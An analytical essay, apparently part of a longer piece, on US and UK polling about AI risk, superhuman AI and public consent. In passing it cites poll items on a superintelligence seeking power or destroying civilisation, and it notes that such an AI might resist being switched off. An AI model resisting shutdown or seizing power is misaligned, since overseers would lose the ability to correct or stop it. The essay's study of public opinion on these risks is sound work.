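Changing a single noun can make two poll results incomparable. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears that AI will do so should also say yes to this broader question, yet YouGov's question about AI has drawn 43% and 45% in recent surveys. Adding the 41% to the AI series would show a false drop in concern.

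### What repeated questions show

A trend needs the same question, put to similar samples in a similar setting. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of long-run statistics, points out that such data on AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. YouGov has some of the few long series. MarketingProfs reports its late 2024 figure on extinction, and the other figures come from YouGov's own publications:

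| YouGov survey | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effect on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | No comparable figure |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| Spring 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Concern about extinction fell by 10 points and then rose by 9. Both changes are much larger than chance would explain, even after allowing for weighting. Question order may explain part of the fall, because respondents in April 2023 had just answered questions about a pause or other threats to humanity.

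Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) suggests that the dip was real. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Support for AI development in Jones's daily survey peaked around April 2025. Three pollsters with different questions and samples found that the public became less worried about AI and then more worried again.

Fear of extinction has risen fast when measured from late 2024 but hasn't changed when measured from April 2023, so a campaigner and an AI company can each choose the starting point that suits their case.

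Quinnipiac asked a set of questions in April 2025 and repeated them word for word in March 2026. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no answer fell by 7 points. On balance, people without an opinion seem to have formed one, usually a critical one. This pattern is clearer in answers about the people leading AI development. The share who said these people did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46% and the share who felt represented stayed at 5%.

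Answers about the pace of AI have been fairly steady during 2026, but there is no long series of polls. An Economist/YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects and 25% were optimistic. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a new sample what it calls a similar question, and 65% said AI was moving too quickly. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 6 points in that time without some dramatic event, so the difference is more likely due to wording or chance. The Pew Research Center found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September.

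All these questions are about AI in general. There are fewer repeated questions about prohibiting a particular kind of AI. ControlAI reported 60% support in Britain for preventing or prohibiting superhuman AI in both 2023 and 2025, and support for banning sentient AI rose between 2021 and 2024 in the Sentience Institute's main survey. Neither series shows any sign of a declining majority, but neither has a published figure from 2026.

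### Age, party, sex and use of AI

The overall share of adults concerned about extinction was almost the same in April 2023 and spring 2026, but the shares within age groups changed. In YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group were concerned. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error for such a change is roughly 12 points after weighting, so the fall among the young and the rise among the old are probably both real.

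Young people have moved the other way on AI in general. Gallup found that 30% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2023 and 47% in 2026. Their increase over the past year was the largest of any age group. TechRadar describes a similar shift among the youngest adults in Pew Research Center data. In YouGov's 2023 polling, older people were much more likely than younger ones to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, but by spring 2026, 44% of both groups did. Young Americans appear to have become less afraid that AI will kill everyone and more unhappy about what it is doing now. Jobs may be one reason, since the share of young Americans in Gallup's survey who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

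Differences between the parties depend on the question:

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, spring 2026) | 52% | 38% | 48% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Economist/YouGov, late May 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community (Economist/YouGov, late May 2026) | 64% | 63% | 52% |

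The 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about extinction could easily be due to chance. Independents were less concerned than either, partly because more of them were unsure. The parties differ more on data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed one within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters.

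It is hard to say whether party differences have grown since 2023, because pollsters asked different questions. Rethink Priorities found no clear party difference over a pause in April 2023. In May 2024, far more Republicans than Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. By September 2026, Democrats were the more cautious party, by 22 points on AP-NORC's question about pace. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so some people may be judging the government in power as much as the technology. If so, the party gap could reverse again after an election. Gallup's figures also suggest that the parties may not simply be drifting apart. Republicans were more likely than others to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell the most over the past year, from 41% to 35%.

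Men and women were about equally concerned about extinction in spring 2026, at 45% and 46%. But 39% of men expected AI to affect society positively, compared with 23% of women. Women's greater caution therefore seems to be about AI as it is today, at least in this survey.

People who use AI are more favourable to it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, while among all Americans negative views outnumbered positive ones. Yet opinion worsened as more people used AI. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the expectation of harm also rose. People can also like AI tools and still fear more powerful ones. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with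 36% overall.

### After hearing both sides

Most polls measure first reactions. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to measure what people think after considering a proposal. For Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it took 1,202 adults from opt-in panels through a 20-minute briefing in the summer of 2025. They read what AI can do, what experts hope and fear, and how each proposed rule would work. They also rated arguments for and against most of the rules before giving a verdict:

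| Proposal | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before its use in important decisions, such as hiring or loans | 79% | 20% |
| Audit such AI when it is already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Make companies disclose to the government how they trained their AI | 74% | 26% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 20% |
| Forbid deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |
| Negotiate a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 26% |

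Respondents read five arguments for the testing rule and five against it. Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, including the warnings about lost innovation and government bias, while between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. Support for testing was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents, who had also heard less about AI.

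These results show that most people will support rules on AI after reading serious objections. The Program asked for a verdict only at the end, so the results don't show whether the briefing changed opinion. Some respondents may also call any plausible paragraph convincing. The first argument for testing was convincing to 83% and the first argument against it to 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Some of the support was also weak. Only 70% rated testing above "just tolerable" on a scale of acceptability, so at least 9% favoured a rule that they found tolerable at best.

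The survey did not ask about halting advanced AI. Its closest question was about the weapons treaty, which would prohibit a technology that rival countries might go on developing. Respondents read that countries that refused to sign, or cheated, would gain an advantage over those that obeyed. Although 60% found that argument convincing, 74% still favoured the treaty. The comparison is limited because the treaty would still let armies use AI to find targets, while a ban on superhuman AI would mean giving up all the benefits people hope to gain from it.

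Support can also weaken within a single interview, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll on California's SB 1047. To measure how arguments affect support for a ban, a researcher would need to poll people before and after a briefing and compare them with a randomly chosen group that got no briefing.

### What people will give up

AI has had very low salience, meaning that it has mattered little to people compared with other issues. In 2023, under 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. By early June 2026, 6% of 3,008 registered voters listed it among their top two, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). People are more likely to list an issue when they can choose two, so the true increase is smaller than it looks.

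In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 25% of all voters thought so and did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. They were about a third of the voters who ranked AI that high, so most voters who prioritized AI did not think extinction was likely.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from polling on the November midterms because the questions had different formats. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Respondents could choose only one issue in the October poll but could rate any number as important in the exit poll. Hiscott and Hendrycks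 (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that even more voters cited corruption or the cost of living, and consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

A better test is whether people changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They could oppose data centres in an interview without giving anything up, but acting on that view might have meant abandoning their party. Similarly, Ruth's neighbour might want superhuman AI banned for good and still vote for a candidate who would allow it, because he agrees with that candidate about taxes.

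Local ballot measures on data centres carried no party label, and voters decided against data centres in nearly all of them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 40 of 41, and Reason counts all but two. Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, so the votes could cost a town construction work and tax revenue. But Reason identifies electricity prices as voters' main concern, and Brookings calls data centres "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future". The votes are weak evidence of opinion on superhuman AI, which no ballot measure mentioned in these accounts would have banned.

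The candidates' results are even harder to interpret. AI companies and their critics spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The largest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

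The election results are weak evidence of public opinion on AI because the candidates' success split by party. Gage reports that a network funded by the AI company Anthropic, which wants binding rules for advanced AI, backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the party's wider gains.

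Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so the choice between them isn't a choice between parties. In June, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, puts the two main AI networks' spending for or against him at $21.3 million. One defeat proves little, but it shows that writing AI rules was not enough to win among Democratic voters, who tend to favour them. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that their opponents had turned against data centres too, so voters saw little difference between the candidates on the issue.

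### Settled caution or a cheap answer

One reading of these polls is that the public has reached a settled view. People have consistently said they distrust fast AI development, even when polls worded the question differently, and this sentiment has recovered from its dip in late 2024. They also do not agree with every alarming claim. In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May 2026, only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, while 50% disagreed. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI were more opposed to building superhuman AI, the opposite of what one would expect if opposition came from confusion.

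The other interpretation is that the majority who favor stopping superhuman AI are answering an unfamiliar question without much commitment. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a ban, and few people put AI ahead of their other concerns when they vote.

A steady percentage cannot decide between these readings. Suppose that 60% of people support a ban in two surveys a year apart. They might be the same people both times. But suppose instead that nobody has a real view, and that each person has a 60% chance of saying yes whenever a pollster asks. The total would still be about 60% in both surveys, although only 52% of people would give the same answer twice:

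0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The real public is presumably somewhere in between. ControlAI's 60% in both 2023 and 2025 fits either case. A pollster could tell them apart only by interviewing the same people again and counting how many changed their answer.

Low salience is also weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular in advance, he says, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Superhuman AI does not exist yet, and people may have real objections to it that they have had no occasion to act on. Data centres were barely a political issue in 2025, by Reason's account, but a year later voters in 10 states had concrete local restrictions to vote on and were rejecting data centres at the ballot box.

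## What the polls show about accepting being surpassed

People who tell a pollster that nobody should build superhuman AI may be afraid of it, or they may dislike the idea of machines outdoing people even if the machines did no harm. Most polls count both as opposition. Engineers might one day remove the danger, but that wouldn't answer the second objection, because a superhuman AI would surpass people by definition.

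To accept being surpassed can mean to expect it, to tolerate it if it is safe, or to welcome it, which means thinking it good that something more capable than humans exists. Ruth's neighbour expects companies to build superhuman AI within ten years and would still forbid it. Ruth would tolerate it once it was proven safe. She doesn't obviously welcome it, because she wants a treatment for her father and would be just as pleased if a human neurologist found one.

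| Attitude | A question that would measure it | How often pollsters ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting | Will AI become more intelligent than people? | Often |
| Tolerating | May developers build superhuman AI once it is proven safe? | Sometimes |
| Welcoming | If it were safe, would it be good for AI to surpass people? | Hardly ever |

### Expecting it

In autumn 2025, 67% of Americans surveyed by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute thought somebody would develop superhuman AI, 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it, and 11% were not sure. The institute reported that 49% expected it within five years.

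In the survey, 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, and at least 31% opposed it but still expected it to happen. Among people who scored high on the survey's quiz about AI, 72% were opposed and 77% expected it, so at least 49% did both. More respondents expected minimal safeguards than any other outcome, though some of those who were opposed may have thought developers would prove it safe first.

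The five-year forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because respondents had apparently just read the survey's claim that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months. In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans how AI would compare in ten years with people who do each of 22 tasks professionally. Only 28% expected AI to be better at scientific research, 14% at running a business and 13% at making complex ethical decisions. Translation came highest, at 45%. A superhuman AI would beat professionals at nearly all of these tasks, so many people who expect one soon may be imagining something much less capable.

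YouGov has asked a plainer question at least twice, namely how likely AI is to overtake people in intelligence one day. YouGov (2023) gives the answers of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and YouGov put the same question to 1,132 adult citizens in March 2025:

| Answer | April 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 13% |
| Very likely | 27% | 25% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% |
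| Not likely at all | 9% | 9% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% |

The top three answers add up to 63% in 2023 and 60% in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share who thought AI had already overtaken people doubled, which chance can't explain. Some of these answers may not be serious. AI Impacts found shares of 6%, 10% and 22% in three early surveys and suspected that polls on AI attract unusually many absurd answers.

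In the American version of an older YouGov question about robots, people can say that most robots already have higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to develop it, or that they never will (Our World in Data, *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*, 2026). In an early British survey, YouGov found that 21% thought robots had already overtaken people, 38% thought they would and 20% doubted that they ever could. Britons had changed their minds about the timing by October 2023, when 50% thought robots would overtake people and 19% thought they never would, almost the same share as before, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). Another 18% answered "don't know", so at most 13% can still have thought that robots were already ahead.

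Changing a question's wording can reverse the majority answer. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. So at least 24% called both outcomes likely. The two answers can be consistent, since "somewhat likely" can mean one chance in three, but the overlap suggests that many people have no firm forecast and find most futures plausible when they read about them.

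Whether people expect to be surpassed is also a poor predictor of whether they want AI stopped. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Women thought this less likely than men did but were keener on a pause. Everyday worry about AI was linked most strongly to believing that AI would do more harm than good, less strongly to expecting extinction, and least to expecting AI to become more intelligent than people.

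### Tolerating it if it is safe

The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to measuring whether people would accept being surpassed, because it separated the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI from the 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed safe and controllable. The 34% seem to object to the danger and may accept a safe superior. The 30% are harder to interpret. Some may reject any superior, however safe. Others may think that no proof of safety could be trusted, or they may fear whoever would own the machine. Those who fear the owner might accept a superhuman AI that belonged to everyone.

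Supporters of the institute's statement also raised concerns beyond safety that better engineering alone would not resolve. Hardin quotes Prince Harry, who wants AI to "serve humanity, not replace it", and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity".

Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The table gives the share who called each one a good reason, among all respondents and among those who scored high and low on the quiz. The last column was not part of the survey and shows whether the objection would disappear if the AI were proven safe and controllable.

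| Reason not to develop it | Everyone | High scorers | Low scorers | Would proof of safety answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% | Yes |
| Impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% | Yes |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% | No |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% | No |
| Improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% | Yes |
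| Transforming society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% | No |

The five highest-rated reasons were within 2 points of each other, which is about the margin of error for a difference between two such ratings even before weighting. Only the transformation of society and values was rated clearly lower. The results therefore give little basis for singling out "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons, as the institute does in its summary.

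Larger samples would not solve the problem, because respondents rated each reason separately and could call all six good. Suppose 65 out of 100 people oppose superhuman AI, all solely because they fear extinction. If a pollster asks whether concentrated power is also a good reason not to build it, most of them will probably say yes, since it supports their side. Every reason would then score about 65%. The scores would look the same if the 65 opponents belonged to six camps, each with a different main motive.

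The results by quiz score suggest something like this happened, because ratings varied more with the respondent's score than with the risk being considered. High scorers were 31 points more likely than low scorers to call extinction a good reason. Ratings of the six reasons differed by only 4 points among low scorers and by 13 among high scorers.

Oddly, 23% called possible extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have meant that extinction was too unlikely to count. Others may have misread the scale and used "bad" to describe extinction itself, in which case the 66% is too low.

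Respondents distinguished more sharply between the benefits. Of those polled, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% thought the same of creating abundance, 58% of ending disease, ageing and death, and 53% of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. At least 33% thought both that scientific progress was a good reason to build superhuman AI and that possible extinction was a good reason not to, so some respondents evidently did not treat every good reason as decisive.

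Although 65% of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, only 30% would never allow such AI. So at least 35%, more than half of those who accepted the objection, did not rule superhuman AI out for good.

Questions about concern separate people's fears better. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 74% were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 37% were concerned about it ending the human race. People can call extinction a good reason for caution without expecting it, but their concern depends partly on how likely it seems. In May 2026, CBS News found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. People who think this might reject superhuman AI regardless of the evidence that it is safe, especially if the evidence came from a company.

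### Being surpassed without the danger

Few people seem to imagine a safe AI when a pollster mentions superintelligence. In 2024, Public First asked Americans to suppose that someone built a superintelligence within 30 years. 47% thought it likely that it would seek power for itself, 40% that it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, and only about 30% that it would radically accelerate economic growth. To measure objections to being surpassed separately from fears about safety, a pollster would have to tell respondents to assume that the AI was safe. None of these polls did so, but a few questions come close.

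For Pheby's *But not too intelligent* (2024), YouGov asked Britons how comfortable they were with AI of different levels of intelligence. They were most comfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, but even then only 47% were comfortable and 38% were uncomfortable. Discomfort with smarter AI might reflect injured pride, but it might equally reflect fear for jobs, since 57% thought human-level AI would be bad for workers.

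The Sentience Institute asked in its 2023 supplement whether AI should be "subservient to humans". Pauketat and colleagues found that the answers were not clearly related to how dangerous people thought AI was. Wanting humans to rank above AI may therefore be a separate attitude from fearing harm. But respondents may have meant only that a tool should do as it is told. The roughly eight in ten who told AP-NORC that human control of AI was very important may also have meant only that.

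Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about limits. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in October 2025:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed" | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
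| It will make the line between human and non-human too hard to draw | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| It will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| It is wrong to create AI, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

At least 25% of respondents agreed both that AI would cross forbidden boundaries and that it would take humanity beyond its limits. The statement about limits describes AI helping people achieve more, not AI surpassing them. Some respondents may also have agreed with it as a prediction without thinking it would be good.

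The statement that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits comes closest to a refusal on principle. Of those polled, 26.5% agreed, close to the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI, but the two groups may have little in common. Eom and colleagues had given self-driving cars and music recommendations as examples of AI, and a person could also agree with the statement because they think AI is too dangerous for any benefit to justify it. At least 33% thought AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed but did not agree that creating it was wrong. They evidently did not take "never" very strictly, or they blamed AI's users rather than its creators.

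People are also unsure whether AI will change humans for the worse. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked how people's interactions with language models would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. 9% expected changes mostly for the better and 25% mostly for the worse, while 41% expected both in fairly equal measure and 20% didn't know.

Research on extinction gives indirect evidence about how people view being entirely replaced. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample, each of 143 to 251 people. In each sample, 66% to 70% called human extinction within the next 100 years a bad outcome and 7% to 9% called it a good one. The Americans in one sample tended to consider it bad even if nobody suffered. Their main reasons were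 the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. A machine that carried on human science and art might preserve some of that progress, but it could not fulfil a duty to future generations of humans. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about a successor, so it is unclear how much one would change people's answers.

The few who called extinction good may not want machines to take over. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes people who would like "posthuman" beings to replace us from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no creatures like us in the future.

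A few people in technology openly welcome being surpassed. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity*, which attacks the idea, quotes the writer Daniel Faggella's description of a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". It also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page, who called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. No pollster seems to have asked the public whether it agrees. Even the 5% who told Bryson Gillette that companies should develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible may only have wanted cures or economic growth.

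### Whether so large a change needs public consent

The institute's statement would keep superintelligence prohibited until the public strongly supported building it. That gives polls unusual weight, and whether that weight is justified depends on why public consent should matter.

One argument for deciding collectively whether to build superhuman AI is that nobody could opt out of living with it. People care a great deal about having that choice. When Public First asked Americans in 2024 about using AI to diagnose patients, 37% supported it. Support rose to 61% if patients could choose whether to use it, while two-thirds were opposed if patients were forced to. Patients can ask for a human doctor, but nobody could avoid the effects of a machine that transformed the economy or the balance of military power, so a collective decision is the nearest substitute for individual consent.

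Political philosophers give further reasons, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies to a superintelligence that governs. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that rulers must justify their power with reasons accessible to everyone. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A machine whose reasoning nobody could follow would have trouble meeting either standard, even if all its decisions were good. These arguments apply less clearly to an AI that only searches for medicines, although its owners might gain a good deal of power over others.

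*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the decision about which kinds of AI to build must also be legitimate. It says that imagining future technologies should be a collective experiment in which everyone affected can hold the decision-makers to account. On this view, a company should not set AGI as a goal for the whole of society.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes that the public report problems with AI systems already in use, points out that democratic legitimacy also includes the power to revoke consent. Voters can remove a government they regret at the next election, but they might not be able to reverse a decision to build superhuman AI if it could resist being switched off or if society came to depend on it completely. The case for asking people beforehand is therefore stronger than it is for most technologies.

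An obvious objection to these polls is that the public doesn't know enough. In 2024, 44% of Americans did not know that leading companies were trying to create a superintelligence, and Rethink Priorities warned that polls might be recording "pseudo-opinions". A government that obeyed every poll would also neglect part of its job. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argues in his foreword to Public First's American report that politicians must represent voters' will but also make informed decisions in voters' long-term interests.

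However, ignorance weakens a yes to superhuman AI more than a no. A patient who agrees to an operation without understanding it hasn't given informed consent, but a surgeon still may not operate on a patient who refuses without understanding it. Likewise, people who answer polls carelessly haven't given informed consent to superhuman AI. The comparison is limited because a patient refuses only for himself, while a majority that blocks superhuman AI also refuses on behalf of sick people who would have taken the risk.

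Better information might also change what people want. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites Hélène Landemore's argument that a diverse group of people who deliberate together can reach better decisions than individual experts. Her argument is a good reason to consult the public even if experts know more, but it supports citizens' assemblies more than opinion polls, because poll respondents answer alone and within minutes.

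Another objection is that Americans and Britons make up only about one in 20 of the world's people. A poor country with few doctors may have more to gain from a machine that can practise medicine, but it may also have less say over how the machine is used. Coleman and colleagues' Chinese respondents were as likely as their American ones to call extinction bad, but this was a sample of 143 people, and the question was not about superhuman AI. If the decision needs the consent of everyone affected, two countries cannot give it for the rest. They could still withhold their own consent, which would matter because most of the leading companies are under American law.

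Polls can't include future people, who might live with the consequences of the decision for longest. They might lose cures that superhuman AI would have found, or they might never be born. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most wanted to prevent human extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. The main difference between the two is the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards, so respondents apparently gave those people little weight. Because present opinion may represent future people poorly, governments have a reason to prefer choices that later generations can undo, though this doesn't tell them which way to decide. A prohibition, for example, is usually easier to lift than a superhuman AI would be to remove.

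The deepest objection is that public acceptance does not determine what is good. Majorities have supported serious wrongs and resisted improvements that their grandchildren took for granted. If an artificial mind could have a richer and more valuable life than any human, Faggella might be right that it should inherit the future. That could be true even if 95% of people disliked the prospect, since the worth of such a life seems unlikely to depend on human opinion.

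Philosophers dispute the claim about value. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them. They suggest that an artificial successor might preserve and pass on that value if a severe threat, such as climate change or an incurable virus, brought humanity close to extinction. But a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be conscious or care about anything worth preserving.

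Being right about what is valuable doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it. An architect may be right that a street would look better without an old house, but she still needs the owner's agreement to demolish it. If Faggella's argument is sound, it is a reason to persuade the public that a successor would be worth having, but it does not entitle a company to build one while most people object. Majority support in the polls would still not answer Lavazza and Vilaça, because a majority that agreed to the end of humanity would be agreeing for the minority as well.
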